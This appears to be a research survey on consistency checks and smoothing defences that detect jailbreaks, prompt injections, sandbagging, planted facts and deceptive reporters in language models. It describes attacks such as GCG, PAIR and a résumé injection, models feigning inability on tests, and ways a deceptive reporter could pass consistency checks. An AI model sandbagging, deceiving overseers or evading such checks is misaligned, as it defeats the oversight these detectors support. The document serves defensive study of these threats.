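# Cross-Query Consistency Checks as Detectors of Manipulated Model Outputs

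## What a consistency check compares and what it is meant to catch

A consistency check compares a language model's outputs on two or more related queries and scores how well they fit together. Many of these checks began as ways to find unintentional errors. Researchers have since proposed them as security tools, on the theory that a manipulated answer changes more easily than an ordinary one or depends on the wrong part of the input. The manipulation may come from a user, a third party who plants text in a web page the model reads, or whoever trained the model. It may also come from the model itself, if it withholds information it could provide. The question is whether these checks reliably detect manipulation, including when the attacker knows about the check.

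### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects everything after it, so two runs of the same question can produce different wording and sometimes different facts. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the replies identical.

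In practice the outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up its numbers, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. A consistency check will therefore find some disagreement even when nobody has tampered with anything.

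### The procedure

The general procedure has four steps:

1. Make query variants, meaning altered copies of a query whose answers have a predictable relation to the original answer.
2. Collect the model's outputs on them.
3. Compare the outputs and turn the comparison into a score.
4. Flag the case if the score crosses a threshold.

Most of the differences between methods lie in the first and third steps. These are the common kinds of variant, each with a harmless query:

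| Kind of variant | Original query | Altered copy | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | Is 3691 a prime number? | Is 3691 a prime number? | Same answer |
| Paraphrased | Is 3691 a prime number? | Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one? | Same answer |
| Perturbed | Which country has fado as its national music? | Whch country has fado as its natinal music? | Same answer |
| Masked | When is my next event? (calendar attached) | A neutral request, with the same calendar attached | The calendar lookup stops |
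| Logically related | Is 3691 a prime number? | Can you divide 3691 evenly by 7? | Opposite answer |

The prime-number question comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, a method for detecting false answers. In their example a model wrongly answers that 3691 is not prime, because 7 and 13 divide it. Resampling does not expose the error: the model answers "no" again, and then again. Three paraphrases of the question all get a "yes", which is correct, and the contradiction gives the first answer away. (One of the resampled replies also swaps the factors 7 and 13 for 7 and 19. A comparison that looked past the "no" to the reasons would have had something to notice.)

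Perturbed variants are cruder. The detector described in *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) alters text by replacing, inserting or deleting characters at random, inserting punctuation at random, substituting synonyms, or translating the whole query into a random language and back. Logically related variants need more thought, since somebody has to work out what the first answer implies. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes the standard as answers that do not contradict one another, a body of known facts, or the rules of logic. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) lists several relations that earlier researchers had tested, including negation (a statement and its denial cannot both hold) and transitivity (if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Anna is taller than Carl). An entailment probe,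 such as the question about dividing by 7, is a further question whose correct answer follows from the answer already given or conflicts with it.

One way to compare outputs is exact match, which works for yes/no and multiple-choice answers but fails on free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. A common substitute is embedding distance. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, a long list of numbers. Replies with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the angle between two vectors measures how far the replies differ. A third option is an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two replies in the same group only if each implies the other. A fourth option is a judge model, a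 language model prompted to decide whether two outputs match. The SAC3 method gives its judge the questions along with the answers, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. It scores each match 0 and each mismatch 1, and averages the scores.

Each of these comparisons introduces its own errors into the final score. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service, one reply gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The entailment step treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

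JailGuard shows how the third and fourth steps fit together. It makes N variants, collects N responses, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of response vectors. For each response i this gives a row of N similarities, which it rescales to sum to one and treats as a probability distribution Qᵢ. It then measures how far apart any two rows are by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions:

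D(i, j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) )

If two responses have the same pattern of similarity to all the others, their rows match and D is zero. If one of them is unlike the rest, D is large. JailGuard flags the query when any single D reaches the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.02 for text sent to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They advise users to retune the detector's settings for each target system. If the model refuses every variant, the responses all look alike and the divergence is close to zero, so JailGuard flags unanimous refusal separately.

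### Alarms that run both ways

Resampling, paraphrasing or perturbing the input should leave the answer unchanged, so disagreement is suspicious, whereas with masking the suspicious result is a match. Suppose a user asks for the time of the next event, and the model reads the calendar and then starts sending an email. The check runs the model again on the calendar without the user's request. An action that served the request should disappear, so if the model still sends the email, the instruction to send it probably came from the calendar. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that raises an alarm when the two runs match. Matching answers are also suspicious when one question negates the other. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is 3691 prime?" and "Does 3691 have a factor other than itself and one?" has contradicted itself.

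Which pattern counts as suspicious therefore depends on a theory of how a manipulated model behaves, and these theories can conflict. *Same Question, Different Lies* (Lin et al., 2026) introduced C³, or Cross-Context Consistency, a detector for models that hide their abilities on a test. (It is unrelated to the similarly named measure of credibility in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026).) The premise is that a model that cannot do a task shows the same confusion however the question is worded, while a model that feigns inability must choose each time how to look weak, and its choices are inconsistent. C³ averages the embedding distances between a model's answers to paraphrases of a question, and a high average suggests that the model is feigning inability.

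Farquhar and colleagues start from nearly the opposite observation. They argue that when a model lacks a fact, it often invents one, and the invented answer changes with the random draw. A model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly name KRAS G12C on one run and then name KRAS G12D on the next. Here scattered answers point to honest ignorance. Both accounts may hold for the cases tested, since resampling a factual question and rewording a test item are different operations. But the scattered answers alone are not enough to tell which account applies.

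### Jailbreaks, injections, lies and altered models

Some manipulation arrives in the text that the model reads. In a jailbreak, a user's prompt gets the model to produce output that its safety training should make it refuse. One well-known example in Zhang and colleagues' collection tells the model to play Niccolò Machiavelli, who has invented an amoral chatbot, and asks the chatbot the forbidden question. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, redirect it from the user's task. A job applicant might hide a line in a résumé that makes an automated screener reply "Hire him" whatever else the résumé contains. The glossary in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls this kind of injection indirect, to distinguish it from injections that a user types.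 The distinction matters because the user is the victim of an indirect injection. The injected task may also look ordinary, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so a filter for harmful content has little to detect.

Consistency checks are also meant to catch deception and sandbagging by the model itself. Deception means giving an answer that the model's other behaviour or internal states indicate it treats as false. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training data is mistaken but not deceptive. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. It worries developers because they use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs, and a model that fails on purpose may get too few.

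Confirmed natural cases are scarce, so researchers test detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known bad behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on at least one test by ten percentage points or more. This requirement distinguishes a model that hides an ability from one that has lost it. It does not show how closely a password-locked model resembles one that sandbags without being trained to, and the researchers describe their models as an imperfect proxy.

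Finally, somebody may have altered the model itself. A planted fact is a belief that a trainer has put into a model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further) on invented documents that all make the same claim. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes using such training to strengthen a model's belief that a harmless data-analysis test was really a measure of its ability to falsify research. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, is an input pattern that switches on behaviour the model otherwise never shows. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use for the attack to stay hidden. A consistency check that uses ordinary paraphrases of ordinary questions will therefore hardly ever include it.

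### Attempts, successes and false answers

Studies often conflate three targets of detection. An attack attempt is a malicious input, however the model responds. An attack success is an input that changes the output as the attacker wanted. *DoubtProbe* (2026), another jailbreak defence, requires a successful prompt to get past the defence and keep enough of its harmful intent to draw an unsafe response. A false answer is a wrong output, whether or not there was an attacker.

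Attempted manipulation, successful manipulation and false output often don't coincide. A jailbreak that the model refuses is only an attempt. One that works may produce accurate instructions, which are dangerous because they are accurate. If a model carries out an injected order to send an email, the attack has succeeded without anyone asserting anything false. The wrong answer about 3691 involved no attack.

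Designers of detectors have to choose among the targets. Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard only on attacks they had first verified to work, because they considered failed attacks to matter little to the system's security. Zhu and colleagues rejected a simpler alarm that would fire whenever the masked run took any action, because many injections fail to divert the model and stopping the user's task for those would do needless damage. An operator who wants to know who is probing a system might well choose to flag failed attacks too.

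The same detector can catch one target well and miss most of another, as results for semantic entropy show. Semantic entropy measures how widely resampled answers spread over different meanings, and is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues used it to predict wrong answers to questions in trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Its average AUROC (explained below) over 30 combinations of model and task was 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it beat every alternative they compared. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an experiment, designed and run largely by AI agents, that tested a version of semantic entropy on jailbreak prompts. The detector missed between 85 and 98 percent of them.

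The size of the gap between the two results means little, because they use different measures and because the first experiment compared replies by entailment and the second by embedding. The tested models refused many of the prompts in nearly the same words every time, so their replies varied little in meaning. These refusals accounted for 73 to 97 percent of the misses. They count as misses if the detector is meant to flag attempted attacks, but not if it is meant to flag only successful ones, since these attacks failed.

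### How researchers score a detector

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. Studies of defences usually report ASR with and without the defence. This comparison is essential because a model that already refuses most attacks will have a low ASR with any check added. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. It is most informative alongside recall, the share of bad cases that the detector catches. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports 67 percent recall at a 5 percent false positive rate for a cross-context consistency check on sandbagging. Whether that is good depends on how common the bad cases are. If 10 of 1,000 cases were bad, such a detector would catch about 7 of them and flag about 50 harmless ones, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false.

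AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so the 0.790 for semantic entropy means that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in about 79 of 100 pairs. But two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the low false positive rates that a working system needs. AUROC also depends on which bad cases are in the test. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic got models to lie in 12 settings and then trained the same models to classify whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training and was about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

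## What agreement and disagreement can prove

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing the right answer. Agreement doesn't show that either answer is right, because both can be wrong in the same way. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal method on this asymmetry. Two experts who disagree on a test cannot both have perfect scores, but if they agree on every answer, they could have any score.

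### Errors without an answer key

Suppose two models answer ten yes/no questions and differ on four of them. Exactly one model is right on each of those four, so together they made at least four errors, and one of them made at least two. The answers alone don't show which one. The models may also both be wrong on the six questions where they agree.

Corrada-Emmanuel's method needs only the number of times a model gives each answer. Suppose a model sorts ten items into two classes, *a* and *b*. Before anyone sees its answers, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items belong to *a* and how many of each class the model gets right. If it answered *a* four times and *b* six times, 35 combinations remain, including one where every answer is right and one where every answer is wrong.

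Adding a second grader can rule out more. An earlier paper by the same author, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), uses this to monitor language models that grade other models. The alarm fires only when at least one judge falls below the required accuracy, so it has no false positives. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders each compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies. The humans called ten pairs ties and GPT-4 called three. Corrada-Emmanuel could prove from these totals alone that at least one grader was less than about 46 percent accurate on at least one kind of verdict. The proof was correct, but GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties, judged against other human experts, was much lower, at about 14 percent.

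"No false positives" here means that a contradiction proves an error, but not an attack. An injected instruction can produce a contradiction, but so can a misread question, an arithmetic slip or an unlucky random draw. The proof also requires the answers to be incompatible, and a faulty comparison step can misjudge this, as it did with "1998" and "1 October 1998".

### A false founding date

A model might say that a company opened in 1998 when it opened in 1989. A checker who does not know the true date then follows up with three entailment probes.

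| Question | No manipulation | Attack on the direct answer only | Attack on the underlying fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the company open? | 1989 | 1998 | 1998 |
| How old was it in 2020? | 31 | 31 | 22 |
| Did it open before its rival, which opened in 1995? | Yes | Yes | No |
| In which decade did it open? | 1980s | 1980s | 1990s |

An attack on the direct answer might be a hidden instruction to reply "1998" when a user asks for the founding year. The model still works out the other three answers from the true year, 1989, so they conflict with the direct answer. To attack the underlying fact, an attacker could edit the company profile that the model reads or train the model on false documents. The model then works out every answer from 1998, and the answers are as consistent with each other as the true ones are.

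The majority answer can be wrong. In the table, three answers point to the 1980s and one to 1998, and the majority is right only because the attack changed one answer and left the other three alone. If the model instead answered 1989 from its training when asked for the year, but used a doctored profile for the other questions, the split would again be three to one, but the one answer that differs would be correct.

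The probes also have to separate the false value from the true one. If the false year were 1988, the questions about the rival and the decade would get the same answers as before. The age would hardly help either, because a company that opened in December 1988 was still 31 for most of 2020. More distant questions might do better. The model may know, for example, that the company launched a product in 1992, which does not fit with a founding date of 1998. An attacker would have to extend the false account to cover such questions.

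### When a pattern counts as evidence

Since a contradiction does not identify its own cause, a detector has to treat it as evidence, to weigh against the other explanations. Write M for manipulation and E for the observed pattern of answers. Bayes' rule gives

P(M | E) / P(not M | E) = [ P(M) / P(not M) ] × [ P(E | M) / P(E | not M) ]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. The pattern is evidence of manipulation only if this ratio is above 1, meaning the pattern is more probable with manipulation than without it.

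Suppose contradictions appear in 60 percent of manipulated cases and 10 percent of ordinary ones. A contradiction then multiplies the odds of manipulation by 6. Agreement multiplies them by 40/90, or about 0.44, so it is mild evidence against manipulation but does not rule it out. If the attacker instead changes the underlying fact, and contradictions are as common as usual, neither result changes the odds. If the attack makes the model repeat a fixed reply, contradictions may become rarer than usual, say 2 percent. A contradiction is then evidence against manipulation, and unusually uniform answers are suspicious.

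Researchers can estimate the denominator of the ratio by running the check on ordinary queries. The numerator is harder to estimate because it depends on which attack the attacker chooses. A ratio measured on one collection of attacks may therefore not hold for another.

### Repeated samples are not independent witnesses

If five people who have never met all give the same date, their agreement is good evidence that the date is right. If each has a 20 percent chance of giving a particular wrong date, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five give it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if a model has learned the wrong date for one company in five and always repeats what it has learned, the chance of five matching wrong answers is one in five, the same as the chance of one wrong answer.

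Once the model and the prompt are fixed, the random draws are independent, but whatever is wrong with the model or the prompt affects all of them. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but doesn't show whether that answer is true. Paraphrasing helps when an error depends on the wording, as it did with 3691. But every paraphrase still goes to the same trained model and, if there is a doctored document, to the same document. Asking a different model removes some of this dependence, though not all of it if the two were trained on the same texts.

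### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

A false account may also be consistent because it is the one the questioner would believe anyway. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge* through a thought experiment in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. The system's trainers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

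At least two different reporters would get all those training questions right. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ when a thief feeds the camera a false picture. The predictor must account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, so the system in some sense contains information about it, but the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

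Entailment probes about the same scene do not expose the human simulator. When asked whether the pedestal is empty or whether anybody has left with the diamond, it answers from the deceived viewer's beliefs, which are coherent, so its answers agree. This is the same case as the last column of the founding-date table, except that no attacker is needed to introduce the false belief.

Christiano and colleagues consider stronger checks, which compare a reporter's answers across many different situations. For example, two break-ins might be nearly identical except that the tampering is visible on camera in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see it is probably a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), a review of 197 proposals for solving the problem, describes a series of scenarios in which a thief raises a screen in front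 of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter. At some point the screen goes up between two frames, and the human simulator's answer flips although almost nothing in the vault has changed. This check requires a way to measure how much has changed, which is difficult. A predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small edit that greatly changes the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too.

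Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical check. Suppose an obscure action gives a 49 percent chance that the camera has been fooled and, independently, a 1 percent chance that the vault has stopped the thief. The diamond will look safe about half the time. A direct translator reports tampering and a safe diamond as independent events. A viewer who does not understand the action finds the two explanations equally likely and, after accepting one, sees no need for the other. The human simulator therefore reports tampering and a safe diamond about 25 percent of the time each, but both together only 0.5 percent of the time. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 percent of the time. This artificial trade-off could reveal the human simulator even if nobody knew what had happened in any single case.

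Christiano and colleagues object that training against consistency checks may only teach a bad reporter to pass them. The reporter could predict which correlations a person will look for and adjust its answers to cancel them. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They are less sure how much computation cheating would take. Keeping false answers consistent across an enormous range of possible questions might take more computation than answering honestly, in which case a penalty on computation would favour honesty. They argue that cheating could sometimes take little computation, but call the argument "very far from watertight". Because they want methods that work in the worst case, they reject any method that could possibly fail. Their objection is a good reason not to treat consistency as a guarantee,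 but it is not evidence that any existing model is a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues themselves offer one reply, which is to examine why the answers are consistent. A direct translator is consistent because the predictor's model of the world is consistent, while a human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits the video. They suggest comparing how probable a given reason for consistency would be if the reporter were translating correctly with how probable it would be for a random reporter. This is again a likelihood ratio, applied to the cause of the agreement instead of the agreement itself. They admit that they cannot yet define a "reason" precisely enough to use the idea.

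Collin Burns (2022) is more optimistic, in an essay on the part that the paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* could play in a wider plan for AI alignment. Burns expects a model to represent only a few things that behave like truth, such as what it believes and what a person would say. A consistency check would then only need to narrow the search to those few, and another test could separate them. For instance, on questions that no human can answer, the representation of human opinion should be near 50/50 while the model's own belief is confident. This test seems reasonable when people know they are ignorant, but it would not work on questions like the one about the vault, because a viewer fooled by the camera is confident and wrong.

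The Alignment Research Center points out that choosing reporters that agree with one another helps only if some of them are already direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, those will agree with each other and be chosen instead. Christiano and colleagues would use a group of reporters differently, treating a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reports tampering. A single report of tampering is informative because a human simulator is unlikely to report a theft that a person would not notice. This no longer holds if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

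### Provers who cannot confer

Cross-checking does force out the truth in one setting, to which Christiano and colleagues compare their problem. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991), in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, studied a verifier with limited computing time that questions two provers with unlimited computing power. The provers want it to accept a claim and cannot communicate while it questions them. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the other. If the answers differ, it rejects the claim. Neither prover knows what the other has been asked, so they can be sure of matching only if both keep to one fixed set of answers. With 1,000 questions, the verifier might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a single departure from that set, but after 10,000 rounds the chance of going undetected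 is about 1 in 22,000.

A fixed story can still be false, so the rest of the protocol checks for that. The verifier turns the claim into an equation about the sum of a formula over a huge number of inputs. It requires the story to be a table of values of a function that is linear in each variable separately, and tests this at random points along random lines. Different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so a prover who gives a false total almost always has to make another false statement about a formula with one variable fewer, and so on until no variables are left. The verifier then calculates the final number itself, using the formula and three values from the story. This lets it check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, far too long for it to read.

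A model that changes its story risks exposure in a paraphrase check, because separate runs share no memory of the conversation and the checker can choose the questions at random. But a false answer doesn't necessarily lead to contradictions. A model that gives a company's founding year as 1998 instead of 1989 can also give an age and a decade that fit 1998. The checker also can't calculate the correct date independently. Somebody could look it up in a company register, but then the evidence would come from the register and not from the paraphrases.

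## Guarantees from voting over altered prompts

A consistency check can be proven to work if its designer first limits what the attacker may do. Babai, Fortnow and Lund did not let the provers communicate with each other. Some defences against jailbreaks limit the attack instead, for example by assuming that it fails once a few characters change. The proof then holds for every attack that meets the condition, including those not yet invented, but researchers still need to find out which real attacks meet it.

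### Copies, noise and a majority

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the brittleness of one kind of jailbreak. An automated attack called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches through many strings of apparent nonsense for one that works when appended to a forbidden request. Without a defence, it succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Vicuna and 51 percent of requests to Llama 2, two open-weight models. But randomly changing a tenth of the string's characters could push the success rate below 1 percent.

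SmoothLLM uses this brittleness in five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, alter a fixed percentage of the characters at random, by inserting new ones, swapping some for others or overwriting one continuous patch.
3. Have the model answer every copy.
4. Have a judge label each answer harmful or harmless.
5. If more than half the answers are harmful, return one of the harmful ones. Otherwise return a harmless one.

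SmoothLLM makes alterations anywhere in the prompt because an attack string could be anywhere in it. It never refuses a prompt itself, but follows what the model does with most of the altered copies. If the copies split six to four, SmoothLLM follows the six, whereas a detector that scores disagreement might flag the prompt.

The proof covers attacks that are *k-unstable*. Such an attack works as written, and fails exactly when k or more characters of the added string have changed. Let α be the probability that the random alterations break the attack in a single copy. The copies are independent, so the probability that the defence succeeds is

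P(success) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Each term is the probability that exactly t copies break the attack. With ten copies the sum starts at five, because a tie counts as harmless. If α is 0.7, the defence succeeds about 95 percent of the time. If α is 0.1, it succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the single copies have.

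The value of α depends on how many alterations land in the added string. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including an added string of 95. Swapping 10 percent of the characters means 16 swaps, of which about nine hit the string on average. If eight changes are enough to break the attack, α is about 0.78 and the formula gives the defence a success rate of about 99 percent. If breaking the attack takes twelve changes instead of eight, α drops to about 0.09 and the defence almost always fails.

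More noise would compensate, but it also worsens the model's answers to harmless requests. With 20 copies and only 5 percent of characters altered, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. Voting over N copies also takes N queries instead of one. Under heavy noise, the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges mistakenly counted this reply as a successful jailbreak.

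SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1 percent on both models. It was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model writes a persuasive prompt in ordinary English. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. These reductions are experimental results, since PAIR adds no nonsense string and the theorem therefore does not apply to it. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption.

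### Attacks that fade instead of failing

Even GCG does not switch off at a fixed number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, generated GCG and PAIR attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then measured how often the attacks survived a given number of altered characters. The success rate decayed roughly exponentially and levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters, they fitted the curve

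ASR(k) = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

Six changes bring this below 5 percent, but on this curve no number of changes brings it below 1.3 percent.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a weaker condition: after k or more changes, the attack may still succeed with probability at most ε. The probability that one copy breaks the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more changes land in the string. In their worked example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, ten copies are enough to guarantee the defense a success rate of 95 percent.

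This is more realistic, but the guarantee now depends on an estimate of ε, which the operator measures on known attacks. If an attacker finds a string that survives alteration more often, its ε is higher than the operator assumed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would already need a larger k than GCG, and that their curves may not apply to other models or attacks.

### Rewording and deleting

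Random typos also make harmless requests harder to read. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include all four from SmoothLLM, describes a defence that votes over rewordings instead. The model rewrites the prompt in one of seven ways, such as correcting the spelling, summarising it or translating it into French, and a small trained network chooses which to apply. Summarising can remove some of the fiction around a request. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt from PAIR sets its story in a world where crime is legal, and the summary omits this detail but keeps the request.

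Semantic smoothing has no proven guarantee, because the proof for SmoothLLM counts changed characters and there is no comparable count for changes of meaning. It did better than SmoothLLM in tests, though. On 50 harmful requests to Vicuna, it cut the PAIR attack's success rate from 100 to 20 percent, compared with 46 percent for the version of SmoothLLM that swaps characters. Vicuna's score on a test of following harmless instructions fell only slightly with semantic smoothing, from 46.8 to 44.2 percent, but fell to 18.7 percent with SmoothLLM.

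The trained network accounts for much of the difference. When Ji and colleagues chose the rewordings at random instead, PAIR succeeded 44 percent of the time and the instruction score fell to 30.7. They had trained the network on other prompts from PAIR, GCG and the same instruction test, which may have helped those scores. But the defence also reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 100 to 26 percent, though that attack was not in the training data. All these attacks targeted the undefended model.

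Rewording can also preserve an attack that looks meaningless. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase a GCG prompt containing fragments of the words "laughed" and "mathematics", it wrote a request for a humorous explanation using mathematical concepts. Vicuna's answer to the original prompt had taken the same form. They then showed people an answer and two paraphrased prompts, and people picked the prompt behind the answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some nonsense strings may thus work as garbled instructions about tone or format, and a paraphrase that spells out such an instruction doesn't weaken the attack.

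*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) obtains a firmer proof by deleting text. Its erase-and-check method removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a set limit, and flags the prompt if a safety filter classifies the original or any shortened version as harmful. If an attacker has appended a string no longer than the limit, one of the shortened versions is the bare harmful request. The method therefore catches the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have caught the request by itself. This makes the filter's detection rate on bare requests the guaranteed rate for these attacks. Llama 2 caught 92 percent of bare harmful requests, and a smaller, specially trained classifier caught all 120 in the test. With a limit of 20 tokens, 97 to 98 percent of safe prompts passed.

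This proof requires the attack to be short and separable from the request, but not fragile. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the number of versions to check grows rapidly, and allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt even with the smaller classifier. Erase-and-check also detects attempted attacks but not whether they succeed, because the filter doesn't examine the target model's response.

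### An audit with ordinary jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks embed the harmful request in a story, a role or a hypothetical case, written in fluent prose with no added string. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences against 100 such prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the prompts came from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and GitHub. In one, survivors of a plane crash must trade expert knowledge with villagers for food and shelter.

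Before looking at the results, they wrote down each defence's assumption and the pattern they expected if the prompts violated it. For SmoothLLM, they expected an attack success rate at or above the undefended rate, because a few typos do not change what a story means. They predicted the same for semantic smoothing, because the attack survives rewording that keeps its meaning. For erase-and-check, they expected the success rate to stay the same however much text the defence deleted.

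The averages matched all three predictions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 32 | 20 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 43 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 16.00 | 13.16 |

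The attack success rate with erase-and-check was 13.16 percent whether it deleted up to a tenth of the prompt or up to half. A fourth defence, which masks 30 percent of the words and has the model fill them in before voting, had the lowest rate, at 10.66 percent. Nearly all of its improvement came from Granite, where the rate halved to 28 percent, while Phi-4's rose to 36 percent. A filter for statistically improbable text was never triggered by its perplexity score, and the success rate with it was 11.53 percent. The sixth defence monitors whole conversations for harm that builds up over several turns and doesn't vote over altered prompts. It accounts for 6,000 of the audit's 13,800 records and raised no alarm in 88 percent of the successful attacks.

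The headline averages are weak evidence because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so their attack success rate could only stay at zero or rise. This also affects the audit's finding that 11 of 30 pairings of model and defence did worse than no defence, since 20 of the 30 started at zero.

The informative cases are Phi-4 and Granite, which together complied with 80 of 200 prompts without a defense and 87 of 200 with SmoothLLM. If SmoothLLM had halved the success rate, as it did for PAIR on Vicuna, they would have complied with about 40. The audit is therefore good evidence against a benefit of that size for these two models and this kind of prompt.

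The evidence that SmoothLLM does harm is weaker. Phi-4's rise from 24 to 38 percent has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the largest increase among 30 comparisons, where one or two results at that level would be likely by chance. Pratap and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Semantic smoothing's increases on Phi-4 and Granite are also small enough to be chance. The measurements contain other noise too. Gemma's success rate rose from 0 to 5 percent with the filter for improbable text, but a filter that lets a prompt through unchanged cannot make a model comply, so the increase must come from repeated runs or judging errors. The judge was Llama Guard 3, an automated safety classifier, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

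Pratap and colleagues suspect that the rise on Phi-4, if it is real, occurs because typos disturb the surface features that the model learned to refuse. Voting alone could also cause a rise. If a model answers 70 percent of the altered copies harmfully, a majority of ten answers will be harmful about 85 percent of the time, even if the typos change nothing. Scoring single altered copies without a vote would separate the two explanations.

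None of these results contradicts a theorem. Robey and colleagues proved their result for fragile added strings, Kumar and colleagues proved theirs for short added text, and Ji and colleagues offered no proof. But Robey and colleagues also describe SmoothLLM as applicable to any jailbreak, and Ji and colleagues designed semantic smoothing partly for readable prompts, so the audit does test their broader claims. It may slightly understate how well semantic smoothing works, since the configuration it lists uses only seven rewordings per prompt and doesn't mention the trained network that had contributed so much. The audit is lenient in another respect, because nobody adapted the prompts to the defences.

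### Limiting how many documents the attacker controls

A proof can cover attacks with any wording if it assumes the attacker controls only a limited part of the input. This approach suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages, often from web pages, and a model answers from them. An attacker may plant a passage with false facts or injected instructions. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can contain any text, but it affects only one of the answers being combined.

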